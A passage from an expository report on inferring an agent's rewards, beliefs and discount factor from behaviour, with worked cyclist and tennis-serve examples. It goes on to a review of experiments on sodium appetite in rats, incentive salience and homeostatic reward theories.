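When an agent makes a series of choices, the observer also has to infer its discount factor. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the policy gives the observer $n(k-1)$ known numbers, already fewer than the $nk$ unknowns in the reward function. The discount factor adds one more unknown, and the agent's beliefs about transitions add $nk(n-1)$. With ten states and five actions, there are 501 unknowns and 40 known numbers, so a unique answer requires further restrictions, as Rawat and Rust explain.

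Here too, behaviour reveals only the product of probability and worth. Suppose an agent in the two rooms gets a reward of $R$ for being in B and nothing for being in A. It believes that trying for B succeeds with probability $q$ and otherwise leaves it in A, and that trying for A always succeeds. Because each attempt has the same consequences from either room, being in B is worth $R$ more than being in A. At a temperature of 1, the log odds of trying for B are then $\gamma q R$. If the agent tries for B on 80 percent of moves, the observer learns only that $\gamma q R = 1.386$.

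| Discount factor | Believed chance of success | Reward for being in B | Tries for B after learning that attempts always succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.773 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.545 | 0.941 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.540 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 3.081 | 0.941 |

An agent that badly wants to reach B but doubts that it can behaves like one that wants B less but is confident of reaching it. We can tell the two apart by convincing the agent that attempts always succeed, but this doesn't show how patient the agent is.

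Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent's beliefs match the true transition probabilities, an assumption economists call *rational expectations*. It is plausible for a commuter who has made the same trip for years, but less so for someone new to a city. Some recent methods work directly from the recorded moves and never estimate transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still assume rational expectations, because they use what actually happened next in place of what the agent expected.

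A less demanding approach assumes something about where the agent's beliefs come from. Rawat and Rust describe work in cognitive science by Baker and colleagues (2017), who model agents that act on beliefs that may be false. Suppose a cyclist passes an open café, rides to a corner where she can see a second café, finds it closed and comes back to the first. If the observer assumes that she believes what she sees, the detour shows that she prefers the second café and thought it might be open. Hoiles and colleagues (2020) instead let the agent decide how closely to look, with a penalty for paying attention, and infer both the reward and the penalty.

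### Inferring beliefs from a known reward

An observer who already knows an agent's reward can use its behaviour as evidence about its beliefs. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to some of the world's best players. One player serves throughout a game, and the first player to have at least four points and a lead of at least two wins it. The server can aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body, and gets a second attempt if the first serve misses. The paper sets the server's reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it.

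For each direction, they wanted to find the server's beliefs about the chance that the serve lands in and the chance of winning the rally if it does. Choices alone can't determine both, because on a second serve a player who wants to win the point cares only about the product of the two chances, and 0.9 × 0.5 equals 0.75 × 0.6. They therefore described the beliefs with 32 parameters and fitted these to the servers' choices and the results of the serves together. For comparison, they estimated the actual chances without assuming that the servers chose well.

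The data came from the Match Charting Project, whose volunteers record professional matches serve by serve. The main analysis covers ten pairings of elite men on hard courts, such as Nadal serving to Djokovic, with 135 to 523 games for each.

A server who always aimed at the same spot would be predictable, so good players mix directions. In equilibrium, every direction they use gives the same chance of winning, because otherwise the server would gain by using the best one more often. Anderson and colleagues rejected this equality for most of the pairings. They calculated that the best choice of directions would raise Nadal's chance of winning a game against Djokovic from 71 to about 92 percent, and Federer's against Djokovic from 82 to 88 percent. The calculation assumes that the receiver doesn't adapt, though he eventually would. Small mistakes also add up over a game, since raising the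 chance of winning each point from 50 to 55 percent raises the chance of winning the game from 50 to 62 percent.

#### False beliefs or short-sighted planning?

The inferred beliefs depend on how far ahead the servers are assumed to plan. When Anderson and colleagues assumed that servers plan for the whole game, the beliefs that best explained their choices were too pessimistic. Murray won 72 percent of his service games against Djokovic, but the beliefs attributed to him implied that he would win only 58 percent. Assuming that servers think only about the current point usually fitted better. Given the beliefs inferred under that assumption, the servers had almost nothing to gain from planning further ahead. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the servers' mistakes come mainly from false beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths, and much less from an inability to optimise.

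The evidence that the servers make mistakes is stronger than the evidence that false beliefs cause them. By Anderson and colleagues' measure of fit, the model of planning for one point was best for four pairings, planning for a single serve for three, and planning for the whole game for one. A purely statistical description fit the other two pairings better than any of these models. The method also tends to explain variety by adjusting beliefs. Because the estimated random shocks are small, the models can account for a server using all three directions only if he thinks they are about equally good.

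The reward may also include more than the current game. A server who varies the direction of his serves to stay unpredictable in later matches, or to spare a sore shoulder, would seem to have false beliefs if the observer assumed a reward that counts only this game. Winning is a much safer guess about a tennis player's goal than any guess about a commuter's, but it is still an assumption. Rawat and Rust note that few researchers have tried to distinguish false beliefs from an inability to optimise.

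### Finding the discount factor

Even if the observer knows the agent's beliefs, the policy doesn't determine the discount factor. For a soft-optimal agent, the observer can pick any discount factor and find a reward that fits the policy. Fixing the reward of an anchor action doesn't change this, because the observer can still find a fitting reward for every discount factor. Comparing an agent's behaviour at two discount factors also requires the observer to know both.

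Magnac and Thesmar, who in 2002 established which rewards are consistent with a given policy, also proposed a way to find the discount factor. It relies on an *exclusion restriction*, the assumption that some variable affects the agent's future but not its present reward. If the agent's choices respond to this variable, the agent must care about the future, and the size of the response shows how much.

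Suppose a cyclist has an electric bicycle whose battery lasts one day. Each evening she can carry the battery upstairs to charge it, for an unknown reward of $-c$, or leave it, for a reward of zero. In the morning she can take the bus, which has a reward of zero, or ride if the battery is charged. Her softmax temperature is 1. Each evening she sees a weather forecast that is always right and doesn't affect $c$.

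The observer first calculates the value of a charged battery from her morning choices. On dry mornings she rides 80 percent of the time, so riding has a reward of 1.386 and the choice between riding and taking the bus is worth $\log(1 + e^{1.386}) = 1.609$. On wet mornings she rides half the time, so riding has a reward of 0 and the choice is worth $\log 2 = 0.693$.

In the evening, the log odds that she charges the battery are $-c + 1.609\gamma$ before a dry day and $-c + 0.693\gamma$ before a wet one. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the unknown cost $c$ and leaves $0.916\gamma$. If she charges the battery on 61.0 percent of evenings before dry days and 40.7 percent before wet days, the log odds differ by 0.825. The discount factor is therefore 0.825/0.916 = 0.9, and $c$ is 1. An observer who had seen only dry forecasts could have explained her behaviour equally well with a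 discount factor of 0.5 and a cost of 0.36.

Abbring and Daljord objected in 2020 that Magnac and Thesmar's restriction applies to a quantity that mixes the present reward with part of the future value, so researchers can't easily judge whether the restriction holds. They showed how to use a restriction on the present reward alone, like the one in the battery example. Over a longer horizon, tomorrow's value also depends on the discount factor, so the equation is no longer linear and may have more than one solution.

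#### When the restriction or the beliefs are wrong

A wet day often follows a wet evening, when carrying the battery is more unpleasant. If rain lowers the reward for carrying it by 0.2, the observer will calculate a discount factor of 1.12, which is impossible and shows that something is wrong. If rain lowers the reward by only 0.05, the observer will get 0.95, which looks plausible.

Rawat and Rust note that Abbring and Daljord's result also requires rational expectations. Suppose the cyclist thinks the forecast is right only three times in four. A change from a dry forecast to a wet one then shifts her expectations for the morning, and her log odds of charging, half as much as it would if she fully trusted the forecast. An observer who assumes that she does trust it will infer a discount factor of 0.45 and mistake her distrust for impatience.

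According to Rawat and Rust, Yao and colleagues showed in 2024 that observing several experts with different planning horizons can identify both their rewards and their discount factors.

### When the missing information ends up in the reward

An observer also needs the right list of states and actions. Tran and colleagues warn that a flexible reward function can fit patterns in the data that are actually caused by unavailable alternatives, recording errors or congestion. The resulting reward may fit the behaviour well, but the observer has mistaken facts about the environment for the agent's preferences.

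The first cyclist in this report preferred the river path by 0.72 and took it on 67 percent of mornings. Suppose that flooding closes the path on a random 40 percent of mornings and the observer doesn't know. She now takes it on 40 percent of all mornings, and the observer concludes that she prefers the main road by 0.39. If the city builds a flood barrier, the observer will expect her to keep taking the path on 40 percent of mornings, but she will take it on 67 percent. Recording errors can also distort the estimate, though less severely. If the path never closes but a tracking device assigns one river trip in ten to the road beside it, the observer will estimate her preference for the river at 0.43.

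Leaving out part of the state has a similar result. Tran and colleagues explain that the state in a model of route choice must contain everything the traveller uses to decide how to continue, including memories, habits and private information. Suppose the cyclist takes the main road whenever she has run out of bread, because it has a bakery. An observer who doesn't record her bread supply will attribute to her a constant, mild liking for the road, and will overestimate the chance that she takes it on the morning after she has bought a loaf.

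The observer may be able to tell from the record that something like this is missing. If the recorded state were complete, the cyclist's earlier choices would not help to predict her next one. Because of the bread, she is less likely to take the road just after a trip by road, so her earlier choices do help. The random floods create no such pattern, so the observer needs to learn about them from another source.

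Anderson and colleagues found such a trace in tennis. For nine of the ten pairings, the direction of a first serve depended on that of the previous first serve to the same side of the court. When they took earlier serves into account, they could reject the hypothesis that servers were equally likely to win the point in each direction for nine pairings, compared with only two when they ignored earlier serves. They think this helps to explain why Walker and Wooders (2001) found servers' choices consistent with equilibrium. An incomplete state can therefore make poor choices look good, as well as mislead the observer about the agent's goals.

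The missing variable can also be inside the agent. An observer who records where a rat goes, but not how much sodium its body has lost, may fit a single reward function to the rat's behaviour in two different bodily conditions and describe neither correctly.

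## Can an animal want what it has never found rewarding?

A rat with enough sodium in its body refuses very salty water, but a rat short of sodium drinks it eagerly. Past rewards could still explain this if the rat had to taste salt while short of sodium before seeking it, but several experiments suggest that it doesn't. A cue that has only ever preceded a disgusting taste can attract a rat the first time it encounters the cue while short of sodium. In other experiments, however, rats don't work for a drink they need until they have tried it in that state, and researchers disagree about why.

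### "Wanting" and "liking"

These studies rely on the distinction between "liking", the pleasure of an outcome, and "wanting", or *incentive salience*, the motivational pull of an outcome or of a cue for it. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) treats learning as a third component.

Experimenters measure "liking" by how a rat reacts to a taste. It sticks out its tongue sideways and licks its paws after a pleasant taste, and gapes and shakes its head after an unpleasant one. They measure "wanting" by how readily the rat approaches, sniffs and nibbles something, or how hard it works to get it.

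"Wanting" and "liking" usually go together, but Zhang, Berridge and colleagues argue in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) that they can separate. For example, a person addicted to a drug may feel a strong urge to take it while knowing it will bring little pleasure. Zhang and colleagues identify "wanting" with *decision utility*, the worth of an outcome at the moment of choice. They distinguish this from how good the outcome was, how good the animal remembers it being and how good the animal expects it to be. Berridge's 2023 article on this theme is titled *Separating desire from prediction of outcome value*.

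Much of the argument concerns dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons release when an animal meets a reward or a cue for one. *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) reviewed the evidence and reported a new study of dopamine-depleted animals. It proposed that dopamine makes animals want rewards, and concluded that it is not responsible for the pleasure of a reward or for learning what predicts one.

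### A cue for disgusting salt

The most striking evidence comes from an experiment by Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013), reported in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. Each of the 12 female rats had a thin tube through which the experimenters could squirt liquid into its mouth. At intervals, a metal lever came out of one wall of the chamber together with a sound, such as a tone. The rat then received a squirt of 9 percent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. Researchers often call the study the Dead Sea salt experiment because the solution was so salty.

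A second lever came out of the opposite wall with a different sound and preceded a squirt of sugar solution. A third lever preceded nothing. The levers were only signals, and the liquid arrived whatever a rat did to them. This is *Pavlovian* learning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another. In *instrumental* learning, it learns that its own action brings a result.

Over at least 50 pairings, the rats learned to avoid the salt lever. They turned away when it appeared and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

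Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with deoxycorticosterone and furosemide, two drugs that together mimic the brain signals of sodium deficiency. The rats had never been in this condition. The next day the experimenters presented the levers without any liquid, so the rats had no chance to discover that salt now tasted good.

When the salt lever first appeared, the rats approached, grasped, sniffed and nibbled it within a few seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, and all of them stayed within 8 centimetres of it after its first appearance. One rat went to the spot before the lever came out. The rats' interest in the sugar lever stayed high and they continued to ignore the lever that predicted nothing, so a general increase in activity or appetite would not explain the change.

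The paper calls this transformation "instant", meaning that it appeared the first time the rats encountered the lever in the new condition. The injections took hours to produce a strong appetite for salt, and the experiment does not show how quickly the lever's appeal changed during that time.

#### The taste itself

Towards the end of the lever's presentations, more than 80 percent of the rats also made the facial movements of "liking", although no salt had arrived. The experimenters started squirting salt again only after these tests. The rats now showed 40 times as many positive reactions to it as on any earlier day, and less than half as many reactions of disgust. Tasting the salt did not make the lever more attractive.

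That night Robinson and Berridge checked the rats' appetite for salt as usual by letting them drink a weaker, 3 percent salt solution in their home cages. The rats drank an average of 20.67 ml, compared with 2.67 ml in their normal condition. Over the next few days they had free access to salt, and their intake fell back to normal. When the salt lever appeared again, five days after the main test, it no longer attracted the rats and partly repelled them again. They had not tasted the 9 percent solution since the day of the main test, so new unpleasant experiences of it can't explain this second change.

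#### How strong is the evidence?

Twelve rats are a small sample. The statistical evidence that they approached the lever at its first appearance is only moderate (p = 0.038, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance about 4 times in 100 if the rats' condition made no difference). The evidence for grasping, sniffing and nibbling the lever is stronger (p = 0.008). The effect was also large, and it reversed when the rats' sodium returned to normal.

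Robinson and Berridge point out that training with the sugar lever had already taught the rats to treat one metal lever as attractive, which may have made it easier to treat another that way. This could explain why they nibbled a lever instead of, for example, searching the floor, but not why they chose the salt lever over the one that predicted nothing.

The rats may have found salt rewarding before they were tested. In the essay *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes (2024) notes that ordinary feed contains some salt and that the rats may occasionally have been slightly short of sodium. They could then have learned that salt was good when they lacked it, and extended this to a much stronger taste and a much greater need. Byrnes doesn't think this is the most likely explanation, but considers it worth checking.

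Some rodents find mild saltiness pleasant. According to *Recent advances in the characterization of genetically defined neurons*, a review of research on mice, animals with normal sodium levels like solutions below 100 millimoles per litre and dislike those above 300. The solution in the Dead Sea salt experiment contained 1,500. The safest description is therefore that the rats wanted salt at a concentration they had only ever found disgusting, when their need for it was far greater than any they had experienced before.

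### Earlier studies of salt appetite

Researchers had known for decades that rats learn where salt is before they need it. In 1968 Krieckhaus and Wolf showed that depleting rats of sodium makes them press a lever more if the lever was previously paired with salt. As the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior recounts in its *Ingestive Classics*, rats depleted for the first time tried harder to get sodium even when no salt was present. Psychologists call this kind of learning *latent* because it has no visible effect on behaviour until a need arises.

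Places can acquire this hidden value too. Stouffer and White (2005), in *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, let rats drink salt solution in one compartment and water in another on alternate days. They then let the rats choose freely between the compartments, with nothing to drink in either. Sodium-deprived rats preferred the salt compartment, and normal rats preferred the water compartment. When the experimenters reversed the rats' conditions, the preferences also reversed.

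Other researchers used flavours as cues. In 1978 Fudim mixed salt with an almond or banana flavour and found that rats drank more of the flavour on its own once they needed sodium. In 1989 Berridge and Schulkin showed that sodium-depleted rats can also come to "like" a cue for salt, responding to it with positive facial reactions.

These results left two explanations open. A depleted rat feels bad, so it might go to the salt compartment only because that seems a way to relieve its distress, or the cue itself might become attractive. In the Dead Sea salt experiment, the rats gnawed a lever that was not salty, even though pressing it had never produced salt, which is hard to explain as a plan for getting relief. These rats also started with a much stronger aversion than those in the earlier experiments.

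In *Dynamic Computation of Incentive Salience*, Tindell, Smith and colleagues (2009) looked for the change in the brain by recording neurons in the ventral pallidum, which carries many of the brain's reward signals. During the recordings, rats heard one tone that predicted intensely salty liquid and another that predicted sugar. In normal rats, only the sugar tone produced strong firing. After the experimenters depleted the rats of sodium for the first time, the salt tone produced at least as much firing as the sugar tone, before the rats had tasted salt again. Rats can't approach or nibble a tone, so the firing was not a side effect of those movements.

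### Rats that have to taste first

Anthony Dickinson, Bernard Balleine and their colleagues found that rats often behave as if they don't know what their bodies need. In the classic experiment, which Byrnes describes from a 2002 review by Dickinson and Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. Sugar water was now more useful to the rats than pellets, but they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain.

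Other rats had first received sugar water and pellets occasionally in a cage without the lever or chain. Those that were hungry during these sessions behaved like the rats above. Those that were thirsty during them later pressed the sugar-water lever much more than they pulled the chain. They had learned how good sugar water is when they were thirsty, which Dickinson and Balleine call *incentive learning*.

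An older experiment supports the same conclusion. In 1952 Thistlethwaite trained thirsty rats to find water in a maze that also contained food. When he made them hungry instead, they kept going to the water and ignoring the food until they had eaten in the maze while hungry.

#### The food flap

Balleine noticed an exception in 1992. To eat, his rats had to press a lever or pull a chain and then push open a flap in front of the food. He changed the rats' hunger, not their thirst. Rats that had trained while hungry and were now full still pressed the lever often, but they didn't open the flap. Rats that had trained while full and were now hungry pressed slowly, but opened the flap often. Flap opening changed as soon as the rats' hunger did, while lever pressing changed only if they had already eaten the food at their new level of hunger.

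The smell of food behind the flap might have caused the difference. But a further study in 1995 varied how close an action was to its outcome and found that incentive learning mattered only slightly for actions with almost immediate outcomes and more for those with distant ones.

Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to see the fruit, and when he put a piece in his mouth he gagged.

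#### Is salt a special case?

Salt deficiency can kill, so rats might have an inborn appetite for salt but not for sugar water. However, Robinson and Berridge acknowledge reports that rats in a new state of salt appetite don't choose actions that would get them salt, so the kind of need can't be the whole explanation.

A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas shows how this fits with Krieckhaus and Wolf's result. In simplified form, a cage had one door to salt water and another to plain water. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt door, while the water door opened by itself now and then. For the others, the lever opened the water door and the salt door opened by itself. Both doors opened equally often. The rats were then depleted of sodium and tested with the doors shut and the lever disconnected. The two groups pressed equally often.

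Salt depletion increased lever pressing, especially in rats that had tasted more salt in the cage. But it made no difference whether pressing the lever had previously produced salt. The cage seems to have become exciting, and the excited rats pressed the lever because it was there. An observer who saw only the extra pressing would have wrongly concluded that the rats were pressing to get salt.

A later study by Shipley and Colwill (1996) appeared not to replicate incentive learning, because its rats favoured the sugar-water lever the first time they were thirsty. Shipley and Colwill had used more dilute sugar water than Dickinson and Balleine, who got the same result when they diluted theirs. Dickinson and Balleine suggested that weak sugar water tastes much like plain water, which every laboratory rat has drunk while thirsty. If so, the rats had done their incentive learning before the experiment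 began. This explanation is plausible, and it shows how hard it is to be sure that any animal, including the rats in the Dead Sea salt experiment, has no relevant experience.

### What the competing accounts predict

#### Stored values

In the simplest theories of reward learning, an animal stores one number for each cue and corrects it after each experience. If $V(s_t)$ is the stored value of the present situation and $r_t$ the reward that arrives, the correction depends on the *prediction error*

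$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

and the animal adds a fraction of this error to $V(s_t)$. Researchers call this *model-free* learning and the stored number a *cached* value, because the animal keeps no record of what the reward was or why it was good.

After 50 squirts of disgusting salt, the lever's cached value is negative. Changing the rat's body doesn't alter that value, so the rat should still retreat when the lever is first presented. If the lever then keeps appearing without salt, the prediction errors are positive and the value rises, but only towards zero. The rat should become indifferent to the lever but not start to gnaw it. The value could become positive only after the rat tasted salt following the lever and enjoyed it.

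The Dead Sea salt experiment contradicts each of these predictions. Storing a separate value for each bodily condition doesn't explain the result, because the rats had never been in the new condition and had no value stored for it. A defender of cached values would have to argue, as in Byrnes's alternative, that the rats generalised from milder shortages earlier in life. Cached values do, however, explain why rats trained while hungry failed to favour the sugar-water lever when they became thirsty.

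#### A gain on reward

Zhang and colleagues keep the learned value but let the animal's condition adjust it each time the animal meets the cue. Their formula for the cue's incentive salience is

$$\tilde V(s_t) = \tilde r(r_t, \kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1}),$$

where κ is a positive number that reflects the body's present state. It equals 1 if the state is the same as during learning. The function $\tilde r$ takes one of two forms:

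$$\tilde r(r_t, \kappa) = \kappa\, r_t \qquad \text{or} \qquad \tilde r(r_t, \kappa) = r_t + \log \kappa.$$

The first form, multiplying by κ, scales a learned value but can't turn a negative one positive. In one of their simulations, a lever that signals intense salt has a learned value of about −1.25 after ten pairings. With κ = 5, multiplying gives −6.3, so a salt-depleted rat would avoid the lever even more strongly. Adding log 5 (1.61) instead gives 0.36, so the rat approaches it. With κ = 2, the sum is −0.56 and the rat still avoids the lever, though less strongly.

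Zhang and colleagues considered making κ negative in the first form instead, but rejected this because it would reverse the order of outcomes. Suppose a rat has learned values of −0.4, −0.8 and −1.25 for three increasingly strong salt solutions. Multiplying by −1 would make the most disgusting solution the most attractive. Adding 1.61 gives 1.21, 0.81 and 0.36, so the least disgusting solution remains the best, which they consider more realistic.

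In both forms, κ affects only the immediate reward and does not change $V(s_{t+1})$, so a change in the animal's state should most affect the cue closest to the reward. Zhang and colleagues describe a test in which one cue was followed by a second, and the second by sugar. If sugar is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, the learned values of the two cues are 0.9 and 1. Doubling κ raises the second value to 2 and leaves the first at 0.9. Some of the rats had earlier received repeated large doses of amphetamine, which makes the dopamine system more responsive long afterwards, and some received a dose just before the test. Both treatments increased firing in the ventral pallidum mainly in response to the second cue. The response to the sugar did not increase in the same way, which suggests that the drug increased "wanting" and not "liking".

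The model is a convenient description, but nobody can measure κ in advance, and the researcher picks the additive or multiplicative form according to whether the outcome changed from bad to good. The model can therefore reproduce the Dead Sea salt result, but it did not have to predict it. It also needs a separate κ for salt, food, water and so on, so the brain must represent which of these a cue predicts.

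#### Predicting what is coming

Berridge himself later made this last criticism with the computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan. In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014), they argue that the gain model describes the result of the revaluation but includes no hypothesis about how the brain achieves it. To apply the right κ, an animal needs to know what outcome the cue predicts and which events follow which. A *model* of the environment contains this information, which a cached value lacks.

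On their account the lever brings to mind the sensation of saltiness, separately from how good or bad it was. The brain then values this sensation according to the body's present condition, $m$:

$$V(s, m) = r(s, m) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, V(s', m).$$

When $m$ changes, so does every reward in the formula, and the new value is available immediately. This explains why only the salt lever became attractive. The prediction can require little thought, as in what Pavlov called stimulus substitution, where a cue activates some of the same sensory regions as the outcome.

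The term $r(s, m)$ is difficult to explain because the rats had no memory of pleasant salt from which to estimate it. Dayan and Berridge recognise this problem and say that nobody has yet fully explained the calculation. One clue comes from a 1982 study by Wirsig and Grill, who found that rats without a neocortex can still revalue what they have learned about salt when they first need it. So the deeper parts of the brain must be able to supply the new value, at least for salt.

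Dayan and Berridge also need to explain why thirsty rats don't press for sugar water. They discuss a 2005 proposal by Daw, Niv and Dayan that the rat can work out that sugar water should now be better, but is unsure of the new value because it has never been thirsty in this situation. Its habits aren't subject to this uncertainty, so they control its behaviour until it tastes the sugar water while thirsty. Predictions from a Pavlovian cue may be less uncertain, because the rat doesn't also have to judge whether its own action will work. This would explain both results with a single store of knowledge, but the proposal is hard to test without an independent measure of the rat's uncertainty.

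#### Inborn circuits that respond to expected tastes

Byrnes proposes that evolution built the missing term into the hypothalamus and brainstem as a fixed rule, roughly "if short of salt and about to taste salt, then this is good". These regions don't represent levers. Other parts of the brain learn over the animal's lifetime to anticipate bodily events, such as a salty taste, and send simple predictions to these regions. The salt lever always triggers the same prediction, but the inborn circuit responds to that prediction differently when the body lacks sodium.

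A second learned signal predicts how well things are going in general. Byrnes suggests that this general signal can predict far ahead, while predictions of particular tastes fade within seconds or after a few intervening steps. In the Dead Sea salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the salt arrived as the lever withdrew, so the prediction of salt was strong. In Dickinson and Balleine's experiment, the rat had to press a lever, walk to the drink and open a flap. While the rat was at the lever, the inborn circuit received no sign that a drink was coming. Only the general signal could motivate the rat, and it had never been trained on drinking sugar water while thirsty.

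The same idea explains why flap-opening changed at once, and why Dickinson felt sick only when he saw the watermelon. In the experiment with two doors, being in the cage predicted salt with no delay, so the cage excited the rats whatever pressing the lever had produced.

Byrnes's account covers more of these results than the others do, but he developed it when he already knew about most of them. He concedes that the difference between salt and sugar water could also matter, and that visceral predictions in people seem to reach further than the watermelon story suggests. A simple test of the account would be to deliver the salt half a minute after the lever withdrew, with distractions in between. The lever should then be much less attractive when the rats first encountered it after salt depletion. The experimenters would need to check separately that the rats had learned the connection across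 this gap, for example by measuring how strongly the rats avoided the lever before depletion.

| Account | First salt lever after depletion | Lever for sugar water when first thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Cached values | Still repulsive | No new preference |
| Gain on reward | Attractive if κ is large enough | Outside the model, which covers only cues |
| Model-based prediction | Attractive | No new preference if habits outweigh an uncertain new value |
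| Inborn circuits | Attractive if the taste is imminent | No new preference, because the drink is several steps away |

Byrnes's disagreement with Dayan and Berridge is partly about words. All three hold that the cue predicts a particular taste and that the body's condition determines that taste's value. Byrnes objects to calling this "model-based", because the term then covers both an inborn rule and the flexible picture of the world that an animal learns in its cortex. The distinction matters in practice because an inborn rule should work only for needs that evolution provided for, such as salt, water and food, whereas an animal that could calculate the value of any outcome in any condition would have no such limit.

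### Evidence from the brain

In another 21 rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that neurons produce after a period of activity. They compared normal rats with depleted rats that had encountered the salt lever, tasted salt or experienced neither. Fos increased most in the depleted rats that had encountered the lever. Compared with normal rats, their Fos levels were 1,700 percent higher in part of the nucleus accumbens, a main target of dopamine neurons, and more than 450 percent higher in the ventral tegmental area, where many dopamine neurons lie. Depletion alone had smaller effects in fewer regions.

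Each condition had only about five rats, so the exact percentages mean little. Dayan and Berridge mention a large increase in the orbitofrontal cortex when they discuss where the revaluation might happen. Many researchers connect this region with judging the value of outcomes, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.111). The rats were also sniffing and gnawing the lever, and Fos can't show whether a region's activity caused this behaviour or resulted from it.

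The evidence for the ventral pallidum is more direct. *Optogenetic Inhibition of Ventral Pallidum Neurons Impairs Context-Driven Salt Seeking* (Chang, Smedley and colleagues, 2017) used light to suppress neurons there and found that rats became worse at seeking salt based on their surroundings, so the region contributes to the behaviour. It is less clear whether its activity represents "wanting" or "liking". *Ventral Pallidum Firing Codes Hedonic Reward* (2006), from the same laboratory as the tone experiment, found that the region's response to the taste of salt doubled during salt appetite, as the rats' facial expressions changed from disgust to pleasure.

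#### What dopamine neurons respond to

*Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports recordings of dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area while rats licked a salt solution. In normal rats, the taste reduced the neurons' activity below its resting level. In sodium-depleted rats, it produced larger peaks than the researchers had seen with sugar. Depletion by itself did not change Fos in these neurons, which suggests that they respond to the combination of need and taste rather than to need alone. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* presents a recent model that explains such responses by how far the body is from its normal balance.

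These recordings concern the taste of salt, so they don't settle whether dopamine neurons respond to a cue before the first pleasant taste. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) come closer to this question with food in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*. They trained rats to expect food after a cue, then let them eat until they were full. The cue immediately triggered less dopamine release, even though the rats had not yet received food after the cue while full. An ordinary cached value would not have changed until they had. But every rat has been full before, so this result doesn't show that the brain can value an outcome in a condition it has never experienced.

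It also doesn't prove that the rats used a full model of their environment. *Reward Bases* describes a model in which an animal stores a separate value for each type of reward and weights each value by its current needs. This is enough to reproduce a change in dopamine on the first trial after an animal has eaten its fill of one food. Such a model might also explain the rats' response to the salt lever, if the brain stored how much salt each cue predicts and gave salt a negative weight normally and a positive weight when the body was short of it. The positive weight would have to be inborn, since the rats had no chance to learn it.

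Pavlovian and instrumental revaluation seem to differ most in how they depend on dopamine. Dayan and Berridge report that rats still learn what a food is worth in a new condition when a drug blocks their dopamine receptors, but the same kind of drug weakens the pull of a Pavlovian cue. This suggests two separate mechanisms, though Dayan and Berridge do not rule out that a single body of knowledge controls behaviour by two routes.

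Researchers have begun to find cells that could supply the inborn part of the value. The review of research on mice describes a group of neurons in the hindbrain that increase salt intake when experimenters activate them with light. Suppressing these neurons removes a salt-depleted mouse's preference for strong salt. A different group, in the subfornical organ near the middle of the brain, reduces the aversion to very salty solutions. So an appetite for salt and a tolerance of its strong taste seem to have partly separate sources. These experiments measured what mice drank. To show whether the same cells can make a repulsive lever attractive, experimenters would need to test the mice with a cue before any salt reached their mouths.

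## What can an observer infer when wanting depends on the body's state?

An observer who had watched only rats with enough sodium would have seen them refuse very salty water and back away from the lever that signalled it. A reward function that assigns strong salt a large negative value fits this behaviour. It also implies that the rats would keep avoiding the lever after losing sodium, but they approached and gnawed it. More data on rats with enough sodium would not have corrected the mistake, because everything those rats did was consistent with the reward function.

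### Adding the body to the state

If the observer describes a rat's state by its surroundings alone, a normal rat and a sodium-depleted rat facing the salt lever are in the same state, and no single reward function makes one retreat and the other approach. If the state also includes the rat's sodium level, a fixed reward function can give strong salt a negative reward when sodium is normal and a positive reward when it is depleted.

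This gives the observer more to infer. If the observer distinguishes ten places in a cage and seven levels of sodium, the rat has 70 states instead of 10, and if it is soft-optimal, its policy leaves 70 values free instead of 10. The observer also has to see what the rat does in each state. Cao and colleagues point out that an observer cannot identify the rewards of states an agent cannot reach, because the agent never acts there. If the rat never runs short of sodium, the observer can assign any rewards to the depleted states without making the fit worse.

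The observer can learn a little more if the rat's own choices could lead to depletion. For example, if the rat refuses a salt-free diet, the observer can infer that depletion is bad for it overall. But many combinations of rewards within the depleted states would make depletion equally bad, so the observer still couldn't predict what the rat would do once it was depleted.

First experiences are especially hard to study. If it matters whether a rat has been depleted before, the state has to include that too, and each rat is depleted for the first time only once. The observer therefore can't estimate a rat's policy in that state from repeated visits, and pooling data from different rats works only if they all have the same policy.

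### Reward as the reduction of a drive

To predict behaviour in bodily states that nobody has observed, the observer needs a theory that connects them to the observed ones. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose such a theory. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps quantities such as its temperature and glucose level close to an ideal value, the *setpoint*. The *drive*, $D$, measures how far the body is from its setpoint. If an outcome changes the body's condition from $H$ to $H + K$, its reward is the resulting fall in the drive:

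$$r(H, K) = D(H) - D(H + K).$$

Suppose $H$ is a rat's sodium level relative to the ideal, so −3 is a shortage of three units. Let the drive be $D(H) = H^2$, and let a sip of salty water add 1 to $H$. For a rat at the ideal level, the sip gives a reward of 0 − 1 = −1, so the rat refuses it. For a rat at −3, the sip gives a reward of 9 − 4 = +5, so the rat drinks. The reward function is the same in both cases, and only the rat's sodium level differs.

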